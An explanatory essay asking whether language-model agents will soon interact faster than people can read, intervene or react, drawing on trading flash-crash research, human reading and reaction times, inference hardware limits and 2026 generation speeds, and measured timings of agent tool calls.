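# Will language-model agents come to interact faster than people can follow?

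## What would count as machine-speed interaction between agents?

Machine-speed interaction is an exchange between automated systems that runs too fast for the people responsible for them to follow or interrupt. Stock markets have had it for some twenty years, with trading programs responding to one another within milliseconds. Language-model agents are far slower because they compose text piece by piece. Whether they will also interact too fast for people depends partly on what "too fast" means. The agents might write more than anyone can read, their actions might take effect before anyone can stop them, or a whole interaction might end before a person could press a button. These don't always occur together, and much of the disagreement about agent speed comes from treating them as the same thing.

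### From a message to a reply

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short strings of characters. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters or three quarters of an English word, though the ratio varies with the language and the model.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes the two phases of generation from the point of view of chip designers at Google. In *prefill*, the model processes all its input tokens at the same time. In *decode*, it produces the output one token per step, and each step needs the previous token, so longer outputs take longer. Decode also uses the hardware poorly. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the chip must load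 the model's weights from memory again for each new token, while its arithmetic units stand idle.

Generation speed is the number of output tokens per second that one request receives. It differs from the server's total output. A server that handles 200 requests at 50 tokens a second each produces 10,000 tokens a second in total, but each reply is still generated at 50 tokens a second.

A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software carries out the actions specified in the text and feeds the results back to the model. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool can be a search engine, a database, a payment service or any other program the model can call.

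Suppose an office manager's purchasing agent asks a furniture supplier's agent for a price on forty chairs. The supplier's software adds the message to its model's input, along with the standing instructions and the conversation so far. The model processes this input during prefill, then generates its output during decode. Many current models first generate reasoning tokens to work through the problem, which OpenAI bills as output although they do not appear in the answer. The model then writes a short request to look up the stock. The supplier's software runs the query, adds the result to the input and calls the model again, and the model writes an offer. When the offer arrives, the purchasing agent goes through the same loop.

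The exchange time runs from when the supplier's agent receives the question to when the purchasing agent receives the offer. It includes reasoning, the stock query, writing the offer and network delay. Ma and Patterson distinguish the time to the first token from the time to completion. The first token matters a good deal to a person at a chat window, who can start reading then. A purchasing agent usually needs the complete offer before it can act, so for agents the time to completion matters more.

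Two companies' agents can do this only if they share an agent protocol, which is a message format and set of rules. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities from July 2026, says that deployments across organisations are coming to depend on the Model Context Protocol, Agent2Agent and the Agent Payments Protocol. It describes the means of detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature, and says that most monitoring tools work inside individual systems. The supplier and the office manager may therefore each be able to monitor their own agent while nobody monitors the negotiation between them.

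### What happened when trading programs met

The best-known evidence of machines interacting faster than humans can react comes from share prices, in a 2013 paper by Neil Johnson, a physicist at the University of Miami, and colleagues, "Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time". They searched millisecond price data for multiple stocks, from January 2006 to February 2011, for sudden jumps. *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013) reports that they counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by at least 0.8%, all within 1,500 milliseconds, and a spike when the same happened upwards. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about fourteen per trading day.

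Johnson's team found that market jumps multiplied at durations too short for people to respond to, and interpreted this as a change in the kind of system the market was. Johnson told ScienceBlog, in *Too fast for humans*, that people cannot take part in real time at scales below about a second, leaving a population of algorithms reacting to each other. He attributes the jumps to crowding. In the university's press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), he says that the algorithms become more likely to adopt the same behaviour and so converge on one part of the market.

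The count is solid enough as a description, but the cut-off of 1.5 seconds guarantees that every event on the list is fast. The existence of fast events therefore cannot by itself establish a change of regime, and the case for one depends on how the number and character of the events vary with duration below the cut-off. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which extends the comparison from 2007 and 2008 to 2014 and 2021, calls the mechanisms behind the events controversial, and researchers disagree about the role of high-frequency traders, among other things. The paper does accept that the short time scales severely limit what human staff can do to steady the market. *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* reports a further suggestion that these tiny fractures add up to instability in the market as a whole, because index volatility seemed to rise along with their cumulative number.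 This is weak evidence, since a cumulative count can only go up and the period includes the 2008 financial crisis.

Machines that interact at this speed can produce large effects, thousands of times over, too quickly for people to respond. This narrower claim is fairly secure, and it is the part that is useful for understanding language-model agents.

### How fast people are

Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, below the usual figure of 300, according to *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. At three quarters of a word per token, the average is 5.3 tokens a second and the range is roughly 4 to 7. There is a limit to how far training can raise these rates. Brysbaert cites an earlier review by Rayner and colleagues, who concluded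 that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute, or about 22 tokens a second, without a severe loss of understanding. These rates are for reading prose without checking it or deciding what to do about it.

People react more quickly when they have nothing to decide. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) measured how quickly 1,469 adults in New Zealand pressed a button when a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correcting for monitor and mouse delays. About 131 of those 213 milliseconds went to detecting the target and the rest to moving the finger. The participants knew what was coming and had only one possible response, so this is close to the minimum for human reaction time.

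Recognising a situation takes longer, even for experts. Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2022), in *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity*, showed chess players a four-by-four board with three pieces. Experts needed 0.7 to 0.9 seconds to say whether the king was in check, and about the same to tell checkmate from check. Novices took roughly twice as long on the checkmate task. Experts needed 0.96 to 1.15 seconds to say whether the king could be mated on the next move. Judging an alert about two agents' negotiation is a good deal harder than looking one move ahead on such a small board, so it would probably take a person more than a second.

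### Three thresholds

These figures give three separate lines that a system of agents can cross.

The *reading threshold* is the point at which agents produce text faster than the people responsible for them can read it. For one person reading without a break, it is about 5 tokens a second. The threshold rises with more readers and falls with more agents.

The *intervention threshold* is the point at which consequences become irreversible before a person can notice, understand, decide and act. It depends on both how quickly the harm becomes irreversible and how quickly people respond, so no single number defines it. Even harm that takes hours to become irreversible may pass the threshold if nobody notices the fault until the next day.

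An interaction passes the *reaction threshold* if it is over before a person can physically react, which means it lasts roughly a second or less. Johnson's trading events, which could last up to 1.5 seconds, are near or past this threshold. An average reader gets through six words in 1.5 seconds.

Suppose the two agents in the forty-chair example settle the purchase in two minutes, over twelve messages, and generate 10,000 tokens between them, most of it reasoning. An average reader would need a little over half an hour for the full record, or five minutes for the twelve messages alone at a hundred words each, so the agents have crossed the reading threshold. They are nowhere near the reaction threshold, since two minutes is ample time to press a button. If the office manager can cancel free of charge until the next morning, they have not crossed the intervention threshold either. But if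 the supplier's terms made acceptance binding at once, a manager who learned of the deal from the confirmation would be too late, and the agents would have crossed that threshold without acting any faster.

People can have plenty of time to react to an automated system and still fail to stop its mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system, some 250 times a simple reaction time, but they trusted it. They had time to notice and act, but went wrong in understanding the situation and deciding what to do, which reaction-time experiments leave out.

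### Why speed worries researchers

The same report, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation by a large group of academic and industry researchers, discusses speed under "destabilising dynamics". The central idea there is the feedback loop, in which a system's output returns as its input. When several agents interact, each one's action changes the situation the others face, and their responses change its own. Such a loop can damp a disturbance or amplify it. Hammond and colleagues take the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden plunge in US share prices, as the standard example, and argue that speed distinguishes flash crashes from other runaway loops. Competition pushes firms towards automated traders that act much faster than their overseers, which leaves people less chance to respond when something goes wrong. Hammond and colleagues expect more such problems wherever fast-moving agents spread.

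Language-model agents also raise a concern that resembles Johnson's crowding. If a few leading models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents, those agents may all act the same way at once. Speed and similarity would then reinforce each other, because fewer agents would disagree and slow a bad move, and people would have less time to object.

There is little evidence on language models specifically. Hammond and colleagues note that most of the theory and experiments concern small, abstract games with simple learning algorithms, and they knew of no case of chaotic dynamics, in the mathematical sense, among frontier AI systems. The argument from trading is an analogy, and how well it applies depends on how fast agents are and what they are allowed to do unattended.

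### Three answers

One answer is that agents, taken together, already interact faster than people can follow, even if no single exchange is quick. If twenty agents each wrote as fast as a person reads, a lone supervisor would have to leave nineteen twentieths of their output unread. This claim is mainly about the reading threshold. Extending it to the intervention threshold takes a further argument, because unread text does no harm until someone or something acts on it.

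Others expect the change to come as inference, the running of trained models, speeds up. Exchange times would then fall from minutes to seconds and eventually to fractions of a second, and language-model agents would resemble trading programs. But developers can use the extra speed for longer reasoning, and a model that writes ten times faster replies no sooner if it also writes ten times as much before answering. Ma and Patterson observe that reasoning models generate long sequences of thought before they answer, which greatly increases the delay.

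Sceptics argue that language models will stay too slow for the fastest work, which conventional code will do instead. At 100 tokens a second, two agents completing an exchange within one second would have at most 100 tokens for all their turns, including reasoning, and fewer after network delay. An ordinary program can apply a fixed rule without generating any text. A language model might design that program, choose its settings and revise it overnight, but it would not take part in the exchange. This is probably the strongest of the three positions on the reaction threshold, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Hammond and colleagues point to mathematical models in which a mostly slow system with a few fast elements can still shift abruptly, though they caution that it is not always clear how closely such models match the real world.

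## How fast do language models generate text, and what limits them?

The sceptics' calculation assumed 100 tokens a second. Most leading models were slower than that in the summer of 2026, but a few services were much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, that generates up to 750 tokens a second. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. Taalas, a Canadian startup, has built a chip that runs one small model at about 17,000 tokens a second. These speeds differ so much mainly because some machines can move a model's weights to the circuits that do the arithmetic much faster than others.

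### Why each token waits on memory

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. A small model has about 8 billion of them, and the largest have a trillion or more. To produce a token, the chip runs the input through a stack of layers, multiplying it by matrices of weights in each one. This gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. That token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so decoding has to go one token at a time.

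In prefill the chip can load a weight once and use it for thousands of tokens. In decode it has to fetch the weights again for every token, because only a small part of the model fits into the fast memory on the chip itself. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, written at the research organisation Epoch AI, expresses the resulting limit for a single chip as

time per token = max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

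Here N is the number of parameters and p the number of bytes that store each one, so pN is the size of the model in bytes. B is the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read from memory per second. The batch size b is the number of requests the chip handles together, and C is the number of arithmetic operations it can perform per second. The first term is the time it takes to read every weight once. The second is the time it takes to do the arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per weight for each request. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the total time.

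A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, occupies 16 GB. The H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so one pass over the weights takes about 4.8 milliseconds. Each token requires one pass, which limits a single request to at most 210 tokens a second. The arithmetic for that token takes 16 billion operations, or 16 microseconds at the chip's rated speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. They could do the arithmetic for about 300 requests during one pass over the weights, so providers serve many requests in one batch.

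Real machines run slower than this theoretical limit. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia chips, one request at a time. With a short input, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, reached only 30% of its theoretical speed on an H100, or about 60 tokens a second. It reached 78% on the L4, a cheap chip with less than a tenth of the bandwidth. Part of the H100's shortfall is the time the computer's main processor takes to launch the many small programs that make up a pass. When Chen recorded the sequence of programs once and replayed it, the H100 sped up by 26% and the L4 by 3%. The tests used fairly plain software, and commercial providers optimize theirs more, but the pattern makes sense because other delays take up a larger share of the total time when memory is faster.

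Storing each weight in fewer bits reduces p, but this too speeds up generation less in practice than in theory. Going from 16 bits to 4 should make reading the weights four times as fast. Chen found that three common software packages for 4-bit weights, running on the L4, cut the time per token from 62 milliseconds to 59, 45 and 17.

### Why adding chips stops helping

If one chip takes too long to read the model, the obvious remedy is to split the model over several chips, each of which reads only its own share. But each chip then holds a slice of every matrix and computes only part of every result. The chips have to add their parts together, in an operation called an all-reduce, before the next multiplication can start. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer in a standard model. If the chips pass data around a ring, an exchange among R of them takes 2(R − 1) hops from one chip to its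 neighbour. When engineers slice the matrices along both dimensions, about √G of the G chips take part in each exchange. As long as the batch is small enough for memory to remain slower than arithmetic, this gives

time per token = 2Lrh(√G − 1) + pN / (GB)

where L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer and h the time for one hop. The second term shrinks as the number of chips grows, and the first term grows. Setting the derivative with respect to G to zero gives the best number of chips and the shortest possible time per token:

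best G = (pN / LrhB)^(2/3)

shortest time = 3(Lrh)^(2/3) · (pN / B)^(1/3) − 2Lrh

A model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, again at 16 bits and on H100s, occupies 140 GB, which a single chip would take 41.8 milliseconds to read. With hops of one microsecond, Lrh is 80 × 4 × 1 microsecond, or 0.32 milliseconds. The ratio of the two times is 131, and raising it to the power of two thirds gives about 26 chips. The shortest time per token is then 4.2 milliseconds, or about 236 tokens a second.

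| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Total (ms) | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 | 0 | 41.8 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 156 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 236 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 162 |

The first row is hypothetical, since an H100 has only 80 GB of memory. Beyond 26 chips, a customer would pay more for a slower reply. The last row somewhat underestimates speed because it assumes the chips are connected in a ring. Engineers would connect a very large group in a tree, which needs fewer hops. A tree would change the optimal number of chips, but adding chips beyond that number would still slow replies.

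The exponents in the second formula determine how much each improvement raises the speed. Doubling the memory bandwidth would raise the speed in this example from 236 to about 310 tokens a second, while halving the time per hop would raise it to about 364. Ma and Patterson likewise say that, for inference hardware generally, the delay of each message matters more than the capacity of the link, because the chips exchange small messages very often during decode. Epoch AI has started to count memory and communication between chips, as well as arithmetic, when it rates chips (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

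Larger models generate text more slowly, but not in proportion to their size. Erdil finds that when the number and width of layers grow in the usual proportions, the shortest time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Google's measurements for its PaLM models fit this well, with best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

Erdil also compared three generations of Nvidia chips, the V100, A100 and H100, on Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights. The maximum speed rose from 105 to 132 to 152 tokens a second. At that rate of improvement, conventional hardware would have taken many generations to reach the speeds some companies offered in 2026.

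### What speed costs

The cost of a token, measured in chip time, is the time it takes to generate multiplied by the number of chips involved, divided by the number of requests sharing them. In the simple formula above, the fastest setting costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. Erdil's full model gives a much wider range because it includes the limited capacity of the links between chips. The chips can read the weights once for a whole batch of requests, but each additional request adds data to every exchange between them, so a provider that wants speed has to keep batches small.

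Assuming that customers pay a premium for faster tokens, Erdil finds that an efficient setup for Llama 3 70B uses seven H100s to serve 136 requests at once, each at 107 tokens a second, for $0.27 per million tokens. The maximum speed is 189 tokens a second, with 24 chips serving one request. At Erdil's rental price of $2 per chip per hour, those 24 chips cost $48 an hour and produce about 680,000 tokens in that time, or roughly $70 per million. The faster setup therefore costs about 260 times as much per token and is less than twice as fast.

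Adding a few requests to a nearly empty machine slows each one only a little and sharply lowers the cost per token. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research division, modelled Llama 3 70B with short inputs and found that cutting the speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second produced nearly thirty times as many tokens per watt. For the larger Llama 3.1 405B, it estimated that a group of 128 chips could give one user 776 tokens a second, or produce 337,000 a second in total if each user received only 28 a second.

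Newer hardware increases throughput most when each user gets tokens quickly, so operators of fast agents stand to gain more from it than operators who can wait. According to SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please*, Nvidia's GB300 rack, which joins 72 chips, has 20 times the throughput of H100s when each user gets 40 tokens a second and 100 times when each gets 120.

### How fast could the hardware go?

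Davies and colleagues set out to find the limits that would remain after good engineering had removed the avoidable delays. Their model is

time per token = max( arithmetic time , memory time ) + exposed time

The memory time is the combined size of the weights and the key-value cache, divided by the total memory bandwidth of the chips. The cache stores intermediate results for every token so far, and the chips reread it at each step. For Llama 3.1 405B, it takes up almost 16 GB per user at 64,000 tokens, so long conversations slow generation somewhat. The exposed time is the time spent on work that cannot overlap with other work, mainly exchanges between chips. The study assumes three exchanges per layer, at 1.5 microseconds each for large groups of chips. It also assumes that the chips fetch data from memory with near-perfect timing and that software adds no delay, so its results are upper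 limits on speed. Chen's measurements suggest that ordinary installations will stay well below them.

The study's baseline chip resembles Nvidia's Blackwell and has 4 terabytes a second of bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor in most AI chips. With 128 such chips and 8-bit weights, Llama 3.1 405B reaches 776 tokens a second with an input of about 4,000 tokens and 743 with about 128,000. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model with 671 billion parameters, reaches 661 and 657. The DeepSeek result may be too low for a single request, because the study's equations assume that every weight is read for every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain 256 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and use only eight of them for each token.

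Erdil's full model gives only 122 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s. The two results differ mainly in the communication delays they assume. Erdil uses the delays in Nvidia's standard communication software, where each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, and counts four exchanges per layer. Over 126 layers, that adds up to 3.4 milliseconds per token before any data moves. Davies and colleagues use delays that specialised chips have demonstrated, which reduce the total to 0.57 milliseconds. Erdil's estimate is roughly what an operator could get from H100s with standard software in 2025, while the limit study's is what the same kind of memory would allow with much faster links.

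With the memory technologies that Davies and colleagues expect in the near future, the limit rises to between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens a second at 128,000 tokens of input. They conclude that hardware can easily pass 2,000, but that reaching 10,000 will take smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms. At 10,000 tokens a second, the machine has 100 microseconds for each token. Their numbers imply that the 378 exchanges Llama 3.1 405B needs per token would take 567 microseconds, at 1.5 microseconds each. Even at 0.2 microseconds each, the delay the study assumes for small groups of chips, the exchanges would take 76 microseconds. Faster memory cannot remove this delay, because the layers have to run one after another.

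### Speeds in 2026

Several companies passed these marks in 2026, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, took two of the measurements in the table below. One was for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, running on hardware from the American chipmaker Cerebras, as VentureBeat (2026) reported in May. The other was for Google's Gemma 4 on Nvidia's new Groq 3 LPX rack. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) notes that this test used a private endpoint that handled one request at a time, while the rival services in the comparison were also serving other customers. The companies reported the remaining speeds themselves, including one for Cerebras's CS-4 system that Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* relays. Anyone can try the Taalas chip through a public chatbot, and heise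 online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports reaching almost 16,000 tokens a second with it.

| Model and hardware | Parameters | Tokens a second | Measured by | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast on Cerebras | Not published | Up to 750 | OpenAI and Cerebras | Preview for selected customers |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 1 trillion, 32 billion active per token | 981 | Artificial Analysis | Trials by large companies |
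| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 31 billion | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis | Private endpoint; rack in production |
| GPT-OSS-120B on Cerebras CS-4 | About 120 billion | Over 4,400 | Cerebras | First shipments in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas HC1 | 8 billion | About 17,000 | Taalas | Public demo; developers can apply for access |

On stage, Nvidia also showed Gemma 4 running at 10,996 tokens a second, though its speaker called the figure self-reported. This is consistent with the limit study, since Gemma 4 has less than half as many parameters as the smallest model in that study.

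Most agents in 2026 ran far more slowly. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), a post on Cerebras's blog, puts Ultrafast at 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and five times that of Claude Opus 4.8 in its fast mode, using Artificial Analysis's figures for the two Claude models. With Ultrafast at 750 tokens a second, those ratios imply roughly 70 and 150 for the Claude models. VentureBeat's ratios for Kimi K2.6 imply about 146 tokens a second for the fastest cloud provider using ordinary graphics chips (GPUs) and 43 for the median. A model generating 43 tokens a second already writes eight times as fast as an average adult reads, and one generating 750 writes about 140 times as fast.

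Ordinary hardware has been catching up, at least on some models. Nvidia's GB300 rack generated 848 tokens a second for a single agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026). The same rack generated 596 about a month earlier, so most of the gain probably came from better software.

Faster generation also shortens whole tasks, though by less. Cerebras (2026) found that Ultrafast finished a sample of legal, financial and engineering tasks 5.6 times as fast as standard GPT-5.6 Sol. This is well below the advertised factor of 14, presumably because tools and network connections took as long as before.

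### Keeping the weights on the chip

The chip companies Cerebras and Groq avoid slow memory by storing the weights in SRAM, the small, fast memory inside the processor. Nvidia acquired Groq's technology in a $20 billion deal. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras uses the whole wafer as one. Each wafer holds 44 GB of SRAM and reads it at 21 petabytes a second, more than 6,000 times the memory bandwidth of an H100.

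A large model still needs several wafers. Cerebras assigns each wafer a run of consecutive layers, and only each token's intermediate numbers pass from one wafer to the next. The system never has to add up partial results across wafers in the middle of a layer, which removes most of the exchanges that slow down groups of GPUs. While one wafer works on one user's token, the others work on other users' tokens, so the machine stays busy without slowing anyone down. Kimi K2.6 runs on about twenty Cerebras systems in its original 4-bit format, with all the experts of a layer on the same wafer. Cerebras says it runs GPT-5.6 Sol with the same weights, precision and reasoning settings as OpenAI's standard service, so the extra speed should not reduce quality.

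The main drawback of SRAM is its limited capacity. Ma and Patterson argue that SRAM alone is not enough, because language models soon outgrew it and both Cerebras and Groq later had to add external memory. The 2026 deployments show that a company can serve a trillion-parameter model from SRAM if it uses enough silicon, so the objection is now mostly about cost. It applies especially to Groq's design. According to NVIDIA, each Groq 3 chip reads 150 terabytes a second but holds only 500 megabytes. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each would fill 2,000 chips, or about eight full racks.

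Davies and colleagues estimate that SRAM designs are nearly ten times less cost-effective than ordinary memory when each user needs only a low speed. Cerebras's James Wang told VentureBeat that the company's prices are in the middle to upper part of the GPU range, but that it does not try to compete with providers selling 20 tokens a second on cheap hardware. Both accounts are consistent with SRAM being expensive for slow generation but much more competitive when users need high speed.

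Once the weights are in SRAM, memory is hardly a constraint. Gemma 4 at 8 bits occupies 31 GB, and the Groq 3 LPX rack has a combined bandwidth of 40 petabytes a second, so reading the weights takes less than a microsecond. But at 3,431 tokens a second, each token takes 291 microseconds. Nearly all of that time must go to working through the layers in order, passing data between chips and running the service. For the same reason, Cerebras is selling the CS-4 partly on its links between wafers. Cerebras (2026) says it has cut the delay between wafers to as little as 2 microseconds and can therefore exceed 1,000 tokens a second on models with more than 10 trillion parameters, a speed it extrapolated from internal tests. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* notes that the claimed thirtyfold advantage over GPUs rests on a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, and that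 the comparison is with unnamed GPU systems.

### Building the weights into silicon

Taalas has gone further and built the weights into the circuit. Its HC1 chip can run only Llama 3.1 8B, so it needs neither external memory nor a way to load different weights. It generates 17,000 tokens a second, or one every 59 microseconds. heise online gives about 230 tokens a second for the same model on Nvidia's H200 and 1,936 on Cerebras. In *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, Willison (2026) decided against posting a video of the demo because the output was so fast that the video would have looked like a screenshot.

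This chip would generate a 200-token offer in about 12 milliseconds. On generation time alone, two agents could exchange dozens of such offers within a second, which is evidence against the general claim that language models are too slow for sub-second exchanges. But the model would be weak. Llama 3.1 8B dates from July 2024, and Taalas stores its weights in a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, which the company admits reduces quality compared with GPU versions. Users can adjust the model's behaviour through small add-on sets of weights and change its context length, but switching to a better model requires a new chip.

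Whether this approach matters for serious agents depends on how quickly and cheaply Taalas can produce new chips. The company says that 24 people developed the HC1 for $30 million, and it promises inference at a twentieth of the cost and a tenth of the power of GPUs. At the launch in February 2026, it planned a mid-sized reasoning model for the spring and a leading-edge model on its second-generation chip for the winter. A chip that arrives a year after its model would suit routine work that an older model does well enough, such as sorting messages or filling in standard orders, but would be a poor choice for an agent negotiating against newer models.

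### Getting several tokens from one pass

The other ways around the limit use the same hardware but produce more than one token each time it reads the weights. The most common is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. It can check them together because, as in prefill, the tokens are already available.

In the procedure Erdil describes, the small model drafts a fixed number of tokens, k, and records the probability q that it gave to each. The large model then computes its own probability p for each token (this p is not the bytes per weight above). The software accepts a token with probability min(1, p/q), so it always keeps a token to which the large model gives at least as high a probability as the small one did. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement, choosing only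 among tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small one. The replacement rule exactly corrects for the small model's biases, so the finished text has the same probabilities as if the large model had written every token.

If the large model accepts each token with probability a, Erdil's formula for the average number of tokens per round is

(1 − a^k) / (1 − a)

With a at 0.8 and drafts of five tokens, this comes to about 3.4. If a drafting step takes a tenth as long as a pass of the large model, each round takes 1.5 times as long as a normal pass, and generation becomes about 2.2 times as fast. Drafting ten tokens instead of five doesn't make generation any faster, because the large model rarely accepts the later ones. Erdil found acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 among Llama models, depending on the text and the pair of models, which would make generation in this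 example about 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast.

Speculative decoding is widespread because it speeds up generation without reducing quality. Erdil estimates that, at the same cost per token, it speeds up Llama 3 70B by 66% and doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, and he doubts that providers without it can compete on speed or price. Vendors report larger gains. Together AI's *AdapTive-LeArning Speculator System (ATLAS)* claims 500 tokens a second on DeepSeek-V3.1, four times the baseline, using a drafting system that keeps learning from the customer's traffic. Speculative decoding requires extra arithmetic, some of it wasted on rejected tokens. The extra work matters little when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, but it matters more on a machine that already serves large batches. Speed also becomes uneven, because the model generates predictable text, such as a standard form, faster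 than an unusual argument.

Text-diffusion models, as Ma and Patterson describe them, generate all the tokens at once and then refine them over several passes, instead of producing one token after another. If a block of 100 tokens takes ten passes, the chip reads the weights once for every ten tokens instead of once for each. Every pass processes the whole block, so the method needs more arithmetic, which Ma and Patterson consider relatively easy to supply. Coherence is the harder problem. When the model fills in two neighbouring words at the same time, it cannot adjust either one to fit the other until the next pass, so cutting the number of passes to gain speed leaves fewer chances to fix mismatches.

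Ganglani (2026), in *Mercury 2.5 770 tok/s Benchmark [2026 Playbook]*, reports that Mercury 2.5, a commercial diffusion model, generates about 780 tokens a second on Artificial Analysis's benchmark. Conventional models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a GPU rack, reached similar speeds in 2026, so diffusion models are not yet clearly faster. Ganglani, a software engineer, argues that generation at this speed is no longer the bottleneck in a working application, and that developers should look elsewhere for the remaining delay.

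## How long does one exchange between two agents take?

Ganglani's advice applies directly to agents that deal with each other, because generating text is only one part of an exchange. For the purchasing agent and the supplier's agent, the parts add up as follows:

exchange time = sum over model calls of [ queueing + prefill + (reasoning tokens + message tokens) / generation speed ] + tool time + network delay

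The supplier's agent calls its model both before and after the stock query, so it queues and prefills twice. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) uses nearly the same sum to simulate agents. It uses a single figure for the time to the first token and multiplies each tool's delay by the number of calls to that tool. Faster generation shrinks only the generation term, so its effect depends on how large the other terms are.

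### The parts of an exchange

Queueing is the wait for a place on the provider's machines. Outsiders can seldom measure it separately from prefill. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about eight months of logs from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. The logs cover about 350,000 steps, each made up of one model call and the tool calls that follow from it. *TraceLab* estimates that a Codex step waits 3.1 seconds for its first token, including queueing, prefill and network delay. A typical Codex step then produces 184 tokens at about 61 tokens a second, which takes about 3 seconds, roughly as long as the wait.

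Providers greatly shorten prefill by keeping the key-value cache from the previous step, so the model only has to process the new tokens. In a typical step in these logs, fewer than 900 of about 120,000 input tokens were new. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran Claude Code with two open models on a pair of H100s and found that prefill took 1.4% to 9% of the model's time as long as the cache fitted into memory. In one test, the cache no longer fitted when they raised the number of simultaneous agents from 15 to 25. The share of input that the server could reuse fell from 99% to 19%, prefill grew from 0.5 to 3.5 seconds per request, and generation slowed from 30 to 10 tokens a second. An agent's exchange time can therefore depend heavily on how many other agents share its machine.

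Agents that operate a desktop through screenshots and mouse clicks are slower. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that prefill, the processing of the prompt before the model generates output, took most of the time in their planning calls, and that calls slowed as prompts grew during a task.

The time spent on tool calls varies more than anything else. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), reading or editing a file took under half a second, running a shell command took 4 to 6 seconds, and handing work to a sub-agent took about 18 seconds. Starting the agent and its container took 31% to 48% of total task time, though an agent that is already running when a message arrives avoids this delay. *SPORK* (2026) reports a median of 1.19 seconds for tool calls in a web-research benchmark, but one call in twenty took 70 seconds or more.

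Distance adds little delay. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre, so a message takes about 30 milliseconds to cross 6,000 kilometres. The software at either end often adds more. Codex's tool calls took on average 1.1 seconds longer than the tools themselves ran, although the median difference was 0.13 seconds. Zhu and colleagues suspect that commands waiting for approval cause the longest of these delays.

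### Do tools or generation take longer?

Measurements from 2026 differ widely. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, instrumented ten agent applications and found that tools and their environments took the largest or nearly the largest share of the time in five of them. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents had a fixed amount of time to write and run code, and tools took more than half of it for every model.

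| Source | Work | Share of time spent on tools |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Five benchmarks, including data analysis and coding | 2–29% |
| *SPORK* | Queries to simulated company databases | 16% |
| *SPORK* | Web search and browsing | 19–37% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Developers' everyday coding | 60% |
| *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* | Writing and running code against the clock | 54–73% |
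| Chang and colleagues | Operating a desktop | Over 70% |
| Chang and colleagues | Automated machine-learning research | 90% |

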